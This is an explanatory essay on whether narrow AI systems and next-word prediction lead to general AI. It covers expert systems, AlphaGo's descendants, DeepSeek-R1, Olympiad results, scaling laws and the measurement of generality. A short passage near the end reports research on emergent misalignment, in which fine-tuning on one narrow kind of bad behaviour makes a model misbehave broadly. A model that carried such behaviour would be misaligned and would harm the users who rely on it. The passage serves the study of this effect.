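Expert systems had a much larger commercial following. In the early 1980s companies paid people to interview specialists and turn their knowledge into rules. A rule for mechanics might be to check the fuel supply if the engine turns over but doesn't start. The systems could do well on the cases their authors had in mind, but nobody was likely to add a rule for a car at the bottom of a lake. Mitchell explains that the systems failed in new situations because the experts relied on common sense that they didn't know they were using and so never wrote down.

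Dreyfus had described this problem in 1965 with the example of betting on horses. He accepted that a program given each horse's age, jockey and past performance might do better than an average handicapper. But now and then something else decides the race, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's recent quarrel with the owner. The list of such factors is endless, so adding rules helps with the cases they cover but always leaves others uncovered.

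By the late 1980s, two large government programmes, Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing Initiative, had run into similar trouble. When Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. People still write rule-based programs for work such as tax returns, where the rules are already set out. As a route to general AI, expert systems come as close as any case here to having a clear limit.

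IBM's Watson was a less obvious failure, because it dealt with ordinary English. In 2011 it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM then offered it to hospitals. A top IBM executive claimed Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, spent about $62 million on a project to have Watson advise on treatment, then shelved it without using it on patients. IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business in 2022.

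A quiz question has a short answer that somebody has already written down, and the machine has to find it. A cancer patient's notes may be incomplete or contradictory, and the right treatment may not be in any text. Winning a quiz, even one covering a wide range of subjects, was therefore weak evidence that a machine would do well in medicine. By the likelihood-ratio test, a quiz win should have counted as stronger evidence than a chess win, but as much weaker evidence than IBM's advertising suggested.

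### Methods that outlived their task

Translation was Dreyfus's example of the field's "most unequivocal failure". It is also where the design of present LLMs comes from.

In the early 2010s, translation networks turned each whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, then wrote the translation from that list. They did badly on long sentences because the list couldn't hold all the information in them. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention. Before writing each word, the network now weighted every word of the original by its relevance and drew mostly on the words with high weights. In 2017 researchers, most of them at Google, built the transformer, a translation system that relied on attention throughout and no longer had to read the words one after another. They tested it mainly on translating English into German and French.

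Attention also avoids Dreyfus's circle, because the network doesn't have to settle the meaning of one word before the others. In the sentence "The bank raised its interest rates", it uses the numbers for "interest" and "rates" to adjust those for "bank", and at the same time uses the numbers for "bank" to adjust theirs. It repeats this in the layers that follow.

Other researchers soon used the transformer to predict text in general, and the T in GPT stands for it. Almost all well-known LLMs are transformers or close relatives. None of the 2017 translation systems became a general system, but the method spread widely. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that narrow work contributes nothing to general AI, since people working on one narrow task found a method that much broader systems depend on.

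The transformer's origin in machine translation doesn't vindicate the enthusiasts of the 1950s, whose mechanical dictionaries contributed nothing to it. Later researchers worked on the same task with different methods. A good translation score in 2017 also gave little reason to expect a program that could write code. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, did report some sign of breadth, since the model also did well at working out the grammatical structure of sentences.

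The same year, Alpcan and colleagues asked whether the incremental work of mainstream AI could ever produce general AI. They answered no, so long as the field lacked a good starting point. Their list of problems that may take general intelligence to solve included understanding natural language. But they granted that mainstream AI was arguably laying foundations, and they listed better mathematics, faster hardware and the mass of data on the internet, all of which turned out to matter a great deal. People now disagree about whether LLMs are the missing starting point, but the transformer came out of the kind of incremental work that Alpcan and colleagues thought could not be enough.

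Image recognition contributed in another way, by drawing AI researchers to graphics chips. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the right category about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. They had trained it on two graphics cards sold for playing video games, a product that looks even less like a step toward general AI than a chess program does. A graphics chip does many simple calculations at once, which both drawing a moving scene and training a neural network require. The network could only sort photographs, but its success persuaded many researchers that large networks on such chips were worth the trouble, and LLM developers later bought the chips in enormous numbers.

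We pick these examples with hindsight. Machine translation researchers had tried many other techniques before attention, and hardly anyone outside the field remembers them. The transformer and the graphics card show that narrow work can contribute to something broader, but not how often it does or how anyone could have predicted it.

### From AlphaGo to reasoning models

AlphaGo is the case companies cite most often, and its descendants are partly documented. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives the company's own account in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), written for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, so a program can't examine them all. AlphaGo learned from human games which moves were plausible, then improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. During a match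 it searched only the most promising lines of play.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and trained without human games. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go, given only the rules. Within hours, it had learned chess well enough to beat Stockfish, one of the best specialised chess programs. The developers trained a separate network for each game, so although the method had become broader, each trained system was still narrow.

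The evidence that AlphaGo's method carried over beyond games is uneven. Hassabis calls AlphaProof, a system for proving mathematical theorems, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, and its published design supports this claim. He says that Gemini, Google's general model, reached a gold-medal level in mathematics with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo", but that phrase is too vague to show what Gemini took from it. He names no technique from Go that was used in AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and says only that Go gave the company confidence that it was ready to take on science. Hassabis also has an interest in presenting his company's most famous success as a step toward general AI.

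*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a more detailed account of how another company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, used reinforcement learning to make an LLM better at reasoning. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training program compared each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the small extra reward for correct formatting. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones.

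With this treatment, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers gave it no worked examples of good reasoning at this stage because they suspected that human examples would hold it back. AlphaGo Zero had dropped human games for a similar reason. But AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, while DeepSeek began with a model that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

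DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo's search, but it failed. A model writing text has far more possible continuations at each step than a chess player has legal moves, so the search tree grows much faster. The search also needs a second model to estimate how promising a half-finished answer is. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, notes that this second model was hard to train, so the main model could not keep improving itself through search.

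Search may come back. *DeepSearch* (2025) built it into the training of a small model with 1.5 billion adjustable weights. The model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics tests, a record for its size, and the training took less than a fifth of the computing time. The result is promising for small models, but it doesn't show that the largest ones need search.

So DeepSeek kept one part of AlphaGo's method, rewarding a system for results that a program can check, and dropped another. The part it kept is older than AlphaGo. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Dreyfus reviewed in 1965, already got better at evaluating positions by playing, and textbooks now describe it as an early example of reinforcement learning.

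Reinforcement learning on checkable problems was not enough to make DeepSeek's model good at everything, either. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the first version wrote answers that were hard to read, mixed languages, and did less well at general writing and open-ended questions. The developers had to add training on other kinds of material.

### The Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) allows a closer comparison because specialised and general systems have attempted the same kind of problem within a short time of each other. In this yearly contest, students who have not started university get six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. They have to write full proofs, so a lucky guess at the answer earns little.

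*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes two specialised systems that the company used on that year's six problems. AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A language model suggests steps, the AlphaZero algorithm searches through them, and every proof that passes the check becomes training material. AlphaGeometry 2 solves only geometry problems. People first had to translate the six problems into formal language by hand.

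Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved one problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved three of the other five, including the hardest in the contest, which only five students solved, but some of its solutions took up to three days. When AlphaProof couldn't solve a problem, it generated variations and trained on them until it could solve the original. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

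A year later the company entered an LLM instead. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a version of Gemini read the official problems and wrote its proofs, both in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. It solved five of the six problems. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental LLM of its own, and the two models solved the same five problems (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

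In 2026 two Chinese companies reported full marks at the maths Olympiad. One was Xiaohongshu, the social-media company known in English as RedNote, with dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three models in its family (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). The other was Huawei, with its system Celia (The Straits Times, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, 2026). Of the 666 students who took part, seven got full marks.

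| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Time | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | From seconds to three days a problem | Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental LLM | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
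| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | 42 | A limit set by the organisers | IMO organisers |
| 2026 | Celia | 42 | A limit set by the organisers | IMO organisers |

Between 2024 and 2025, the score rose by only one problem, from the top of the silver range to the minimum for gold, though on a different set of problems. The conditions changed far more. In 2025 nobody had to translate anything, and the work took hours instead of days.

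Some of the 2026 results are weaker evidence than others. The investor Deedy Das said he had given the same problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42. But Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude graded those answers. Only the two Chinese entries went through the official process. Even official grading covers only the answers. In 2025 Luong and Lockhart noted that the IMO had confirmed Gemini's solutions were correct but had not examined the model or how the company ran it.

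The general system that beat two specialists in 2025 was also partly specialised itself. Google gave this version of Gemini extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and other problems that take many steps, along with a collection of high-quality solutions and some hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. Still, the underlying model could do a great deal besides mathematics. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached that level two months later, in a contest where AlphaGeometry 2 could not have attempted any of the problems.

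### What the specialised systems passed on

If AlphaProof was a step toward Gemini's result, something from AlphaProof must have contributed to that result. Hassabis says AlphaProof laid the foundation for the company's most capable general models, but doesn't say what that foundation was. Some of the theorem-proving data used to train Gemini may have come from AlphaProof, though Luong and Lockhart don't say so.

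The people are easier to trace. Thang Luong led the geometry work in 2024 and the whole effort in 2025. Lockhart, who helped coordinate the 2025 effort, had worked on AlphaProof. Aja Huang, who placed the stones for AlphaGo in the match against Lee Sedol, is credited in both years. A company that has spent years on specialised provers has staff who know what a good proof looks like and how to train a system to find one, and they keep this knowledge when they change projects.

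But Gemini's approach developed alongside AlphaProof's rather than simply succeeding it. In 2024 Google DeepMind was already testing a system built on Gemini that reasoned in ordinary language, and said it showed great promise on that year's problems. By then, the specialised systems depended on general ones at least as clearly as general ones depended on them. AlphaProof started from a language model already trained on text, and a version of Gemini translated about a million problems into formal language for it to practise on. AlphaGeometry 2 had a language model based on Gemini.

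OpenAI's result is another reason for doubt. The company had not entered a specialised system the year before, yet it got the same score as Google on the same five problems. Xiaohongshu then got full marks at its first attempt. Neither case proves that the specialised work was unnecessary, since companies read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. But it seems a company could get these results without its own equivalent of AlphaProof.

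One advantage of the specialised systems over their successors is that a computer can check a proof in Lean, however long it is. Experts had to read Gemini's proofs to confirm that they were right. Google was still developing AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry after Gemini had outscored them, and Luong and Lockhart expected the most useful tools for mathematicians to combine fluent language with formal checking.

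## How training on one task produced broad ability

The LLMs that overtook AlphaProof were first trained to predict how a text continues, a task that looks no broader than proving theorems. Yet people use them for translation, programming and Olympiad mathematics. This makes next-word prediction the hardest case for the tree-and-moon argument to explain, because skill at a seemingly narrow task carried over to many others.

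### Predicting the next word

Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program checks which token came next and calculates the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. The loss is 0.69 if the network gave it 50%, and 4.61 if the network gave it 1%. The program then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss slightly, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. Developers call this stage pretraining.

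Nobody explicitly teaches the network grammar or geography, but learning both helps lower its loss. After "The keys to the old cabinet", a network does better if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is", which requires matching the verb to "keys" rather than to the nearer noun. After "The capital of Hungary is", a stored fact helps. After "She had 17 apples and gave away 9, so she was left with", the most reliable way to predict the next word is to subtract.

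Memory alone would be of limited use to a network, because most long sentences are new. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which the networks trained on less text than the collection contained, so they rarely encountered a passage twice. A memorized answer to a subtraction problem helps only when the same problem appears again, whereas a method of subtraction helps with every such problem in the collection. The method is therefore more useful than memorized answers when the text is varied and the number of weights is limited.

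That explains why training could produce a method, but it doesn't show that training did so in any particular case. A network may get a sum right because it has seen many similar ones. Prediction also only favours truth where the writers were truthful. On a page of conspiracy theories, a network gets the lowest loss by predicting more conspiracy theories.

The breadth of an LLM's abilities depends heavily on its training text. If developers trained the same network, with the same loss, only on records of chess games, it would learn about chess. Next-word prediction is narrow because it poses one kind of question and uses one score, but ordinary text covers most of what people write about. LLMs are therefore a good example of broad ability coming from a narrow objective, but not from narrow material.

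### Tasks nobody had set

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) were the first systems to make many people notice that training on one task could produce broad ability. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, used them to distinguish two approaches to AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately. In the generalisation-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no training on them, by generalising from earlier experience.

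Ngo compared the first approach to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people still had to adapt to each use. He put the reinforcement learning systems of the time in this group because they needed a lot of practice at a particular game, such as Go, StarCraft or Dota, to play it well. GPT-2 was his example of the second approach. Its developers had trained it to predict the next word, and without further training it got the best results yet on many other language tasks.

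With GPT-3, people could see the same thing for themselves through few-shot learning. A user types three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word. GPT-3 writes the French for the fourth word because that is the most likely continuation, and none of its weights change. In 2017, anyone who wanted a translation program had to collect millions of sentence pairs and train a network on them.

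People are the best evidence that the second approach can work. Ngo points out that evolution and childhood gave us skills such as rapid learning, language and dealing with other people. We reuse those skills in our jobs, though almost none of that learning involved the work we are paid for. He thinks abstraction, which lets us find structure that different situations share, matters most. Someone watching people make stone tools would not have seen it as progress toward modern work such as tax law. The human case shows that training on one set of tasks can lead to ability at very different ones, but it doesn't show that predicting text is this kind of training.

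Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers could reach superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks with the task-based approach, but Ngo doubted it.

In April 2021 Ngo replied to Mitchell's paper on an online forum. He thought her discussion of the first fallacy was too brief to evaluate easily. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited practice data, such as StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he called it "misguided" to say that GPT-3 was not a step toward general intelligence, given the importance of few-shot learning.

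This is a good reply to the no-evidence claim, because GPT-3's skill, unlike a chess program's, carried over to some tasks nobody had built it for. It's a weaker reply to the low-ceiling claim, since a system could learn easy tasks from three examples but never manage hard ones.

### What the scaling law predicts

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. OpenAI had some reason to expect that this would help, because Jared Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that a model's loss falls predictably as its size grows. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, then trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted this scaling law to the results:

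L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the average loss per token on new text.
- N is the number of parameters, meaning adjustable weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training.
- E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited N and D. It should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that is left because a writer could reasonably have continued in several ways.
- A and a describe the extra loss from having a finite network. A sets its size and a sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
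- B and b do the same for the extra loss from finite training.

The five constants have to be estimated from data. The best-documented values are in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a correction by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), who recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published graph. *Chinchilla Scaling* gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

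For example, Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, has 70 billion parameters, so N^a is about 5,915 and the second term is 482.01/5,915, or 0.081. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, so D^b is about 27,740 and the third term is 0.075. Adding E to the unrounded terms gives a loss of 1.974. That loss corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 14% for the right token, and a loss of E would correspond to about 16%.

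| Sizes taken from | N | D | A/N^a | B/D^b | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla on both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

These losses are the formula's estimates for models trained on text like Chinchilla's, not measurements. OpenAI prepared its text differently, so GPT-3's measured loss isn't comparable.

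Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from smaller models that a network a quarter the size of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, would do better than Gopher if trained on four times as much text. That network, Chinchilla, took about as much computation to train as Gopher and did perform better. In general, parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as the computing budget grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives why. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to computation raised to the power (a − b)/(a + b), which is close to zero because a and b are nearly equal. With the corrected constants, a hundredfold increase in computation lowers the best ratio by only about 11%.

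The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a small model for much longer because it's cheaper to run.

Like the imaginary methods A and B earlier, the law has a built-in limit, E, below which the loss cannot fall. Unlike with those methods, researchers know the formula, but they disagree about the value of E. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues put it at 1.82, largely because the original fitting program had stopped too early. The difference of about 0.12 is three-quarters as large as the gap of 0.16 between Chinchilla's loss and the limit in the corrected version. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula accurately describes the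 runs it was fitted to, but predicts the loss of larger runs less accurately as the gap in computation widens.

Even if we could predict L perfectly, we wouldn't know which abilities a model will have, because L is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on subtraction, and a network raises the probability it gives those tokens from 10% to 90%. Its loss on them falls by 2.2, but L falls by only 0.0002, which is too little for anyone to notice that the network has learned to subtract. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.026 below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects.

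A network that reached E would not necessarily be a general intelligence either. It would give every possible next token the right probability, and to do that for physics papers it would need to capture a great deal of physics. But it would predict people's mistakes as accurately as their insights. The law also covers only text like the training text, so it doesn't predict how the network would handle a problem nobody had written about, or whether it could learn a job over several months. And general intelligence may not require getting near E, because people have it and are far from perfect at predicting text.

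### Why more computation kept helping

The scaling law doesn't explain why such a crude objective works so well. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) offers a historical reason to expect this. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern repeatedly. Researchers build what they know about a task into their program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress levels off. Eventually someone else wins with a more general method that can use the far larger amount of computation that has since become cheap. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

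Speech recognition is one of his examples. In the 1970s, DARPA, an American military research agency, sponsored a competition in which some entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using statistical methods, which relied less on this knowledge and did much more calculation. Neural networks later used even less of this knowledge and even more calculation. He tells similar stories about chess, Go and computer vision.

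If Sutton is right, the researchers who built in human knowledge were climbing trees, and a general method is closer to a rocket. But his lesson is about methods, and most of the systems in his examples were narrow. Deep Blue was narrow, and it relied on hand-made scoring as well as general search. Sutton also chose fields in which more computation eventually won, so we can't tell from his examples how often it doesn't.

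LLMs fit Sutton's "bitter lesson" only partly. Their developers build in very little about grammar or logic, but people wrote nearly all the pretraining text, and Sutton wanted systems "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

### Instructions, checked answers and the ladder

A pretrained system continues text, which may not help the user. Asked for the capital of Hungary, it may respond with four more quiz questions, because quiz questions often come in lists. So developers train it further on a smaller collection of requests with good replies. People then compare pairs of replies, and reinforcement learning makes the system more likely to give the kind they prefer.

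In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model can't have known more than GPT-3, but it was better at using what it knew. OpenAI also found that the model followed kinds of instructions that were rare in this training, such as questions about computer code.

The next stage, which DeepSeek used, is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model is no longer trained to imitate human text, so it can learn to produce solutions that work rather than solutions that only look like what people write.

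In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a longer series of such stages as a ladder of generality. At each rung, people have to do less work to get a computer to take on a new task. Near the bottom are machines built for one calculation, followed by computers that people can reprogram. With machine learning, people supply examples instead of writing rules. Pretrained models need fewer examples, and a model that follows instructions may need only a sentence.

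Each rung of the ladder rests on the ones below, so earlier work isn't wasted, as it is for the man in the tree, who has to climb down and start again. Nobody knows how many rungs are missing or whether the next will be anything like the last. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a special rung where everything changes. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argues that AGI would not mark a discontinuity in what AI systems are like or in their effects.

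One advantage of the ladder is that we can measure the effort each new task takes, but that effort varies greatly between tasks. An LLM can translate text when given a one-sentence prompt, but no such prompt will make it able to drive a car.

### Whether narrow training spreads

If LLMs generalise, training one on a single subject should sometimes improve it at others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics. It first examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had failed to carry their gains over to other subjects.

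These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's solutions that reached the right answer. Another wrote its own solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when the final answer was right. The scores below are percentages, and the imitation column is for the copy that learned from the larger model's long reasoning.

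| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

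Both copies got much better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised the programming score by about 11 points, while imitation lowered it by about 8 and seriously damaged common sense and instruction-following. Both copies trained on the same problems, so the narrowness of the material can't have determined whether the gains spread, and the training method mattered more.

Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning disturbs the network less than imitation does. On mathematics, their measure of how far the network's internal activity had moved was 8.5 with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with imitation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two figures were nearly the same, 36.9 and 38.2, on the tests that need little reasoning, where the imitating copy did so badly.

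The planning result also calls for caution. Both kinds of training raised the score from about 11% to over 65%, but with only pretraining, the model may have scored low partly because it didn't give its answers in the expected form. This test accounts for more than four-fifths of the average relative gain that reinforcement learning produced on the four tests from science to medicine. The programming result is more convincing, because imitation lowered the score. But Qwen had presumably read a lot of code in pretraining, so practice at mathematics may have made an existing ability more reliable without creating a new one.

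Narrow training can also have broad effects that are unwelcome. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specific set of examples, could change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of those examples. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

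Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the damage is broad but uneven. They compared a model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The change in activity on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the change on the test questions. They could also partly predict how well the model would behave on each test question after fine-tuning from its activity on those questions beforehand. They tried different training schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but found no strong example.

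When training on one task makes an LLM behave badly on other subjects, that is evidence against picturing the LLM as a large collection of separate skills, because training one separate skill would leave the rest unchanged. It isn't evidence of growing general ability, because the model hasn't become more capable. A chess network has nothing else for the training to affect. What spreads in an LLM depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

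### Breadth or coverage

A critic can accept these experiments and still deny that LLMs are general. Developers added code to the training because they wanted models to write programs, and problems with checkable answers because they wanted models to do mathematics. On this view, an LLM can do only what its training included, and its abilities are broad because developers have added so many tasks.

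The early surprises fit this view better than they seem to. OpenAI did not specifically train GPT-3 to translate, but the web contains many translated pages, so its training included translation anyway. A large enough body of text can include tasks that nobody deliberately chose.

A good deal of evidence supports the critic. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes how developers train current models on specific tasks in reinforcement learning "gyms" and then freeze the weights. Gemini's extra practice at proofs and the other material DeepSeek had to add fit the same pattern. Most of the models Huan and colleagues surveyed became good at the subject their developers had worked on but didn't improve much elsewhere.

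Driving is an even harder case. An American teenager may pass a driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice. As Transformer notes, an LLM that has read every book about driving can't drive, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and can't write an article. The comparison somewhat understates the teenager's preparation, since by Ngo's argument those 50 hours come on top of a childhood spent seeing and moving, and of everything evolution supplied. But the critic's point is that the teenager can reuse that earlier learning on a new task, and the machines apparently can't reuse theirs nearly as well.

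In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) doesn't dispute the scaling laws, but argues that higher benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because the benchmarks test only some of them. Bakshi lists 23 candidate requirements and makes five predictions, each with a result that would refute it, and so can't fairly be accused of Papert's "modus post ponens".

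The best evidence against the coverage view is that some training helps with tasks it doesn't contain. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen's programming score, which it shouldn't have done if an LLM's abilities were just a list of separate skills. Users also constantly ask for combinations that can't all have been in the training, such as a tenancy agreement explained to a ten-year-old in rhyme. To respond well, a model has to have learned the parts in a form it can combine. The critic can answer that each part was in the training, and that combining familiar parts is a modest kind of generality. That seems right, but it is still more generality than any chess program had.

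The two views lead to different predictions about the next task. If breadth is only coverage, the hundredth task should take about as much training as the first, and ability should fall off sharply once a task stops resembling the training. If it's generality, each new task should need less practice than the one before. Huan and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, but they excluded programming only from the last stage of training. A cleaner test would also exclude a whole kind of task from pretraining, which is difficult when the training text is most of the web. Researchers can also write unfamiliar puzzles, like those in the ARC-AGI benchmarks.

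Training on more tasks might still make AI much more capable. If developers could train a model on nearly everything people do, it would meet the first half of the definition of general AI, the ability to do the tasks, but not the second, the ability to learn them. This would be close to the task-based future Drexler described. But developers would have to supply practice for every task, which is easiest where examples are plentiful and a program can check the answer. It's much harder for work such as running a small charity, where no two years are alike and it may take a decade to find out whether a decision was right.

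## How generality is measured, and what current systems score

To distinguish general ability from wide coverage, researchers have to measure generality separately from skill at particular tasks. This is hard because, as Roitblat warned, you can't tell from a score how a system got it. So researchers look for patterns across many scores, compare systems with people one ability at a time, write tasks that nobody has practised, and search for simple tasks that strong systems fail.

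### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general ability explained the pattern. Psychologists now look for a general factor, a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Researchers have begun to look for one in AI models too.

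The scores in this table are invented, to show how the method works.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 40 | −1.8 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 60 | −1.1 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 50 | −0.4 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 70 | 1.1 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 80 | 2.2 |

The researcher first puts the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, then correlates each pair of tests. Here maths correlates at 0.9 with both coding and science, and coding correlates at 0.7 with science. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, called the first component, is the model's general score. The weights are 0.61 for maths and 0.56 for each of the others. The general score has a variance of 2.67. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, or 3 in total, so the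 general score accounts for 2.67/3, or 89%, of the variation.

One number per model therefore captures most of the table, but that doesn't show that one ability produced the scores. Some psychologists accept the general factor as a summary but think it arises because each test draws on many small abilities, and different tests share some of them.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the method to published scores of models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks, which cover exam questions, school arithmetic, contest mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. Scores on all five correlated positively with one another, and the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40 to 60% in people.

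The percentage measures how closely scores on different tests rise and fall together, so it doesn't show that LLMs are more generally intelligent than people. It can be high even in a group of models that are bad at everything, provided they are bad to different degrees.

### Why scores can rise together

Larger and newer models tend to be better at everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose four small models each score either 20 or 40 in maths and either 20 or 40 in translation, with one model for each combination. Four large models follow the same pattern but score 40 points higher on both tests. The correlation between maths and translation scores is zero within each group, but across all eight models it is 0.8, and the first component accounts for 90% of the variation, because the two otherwise separate skills both improve with size.

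Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only how far each model was above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. He also compared models released close together, and the first component accounted for 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among seven from the following six months.

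So the general factor isn't just the result of comparing old models with new ones. But companies release large and small models in the same month, so removing the effect of time doesn't remove the effect of size. Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models in his collection.

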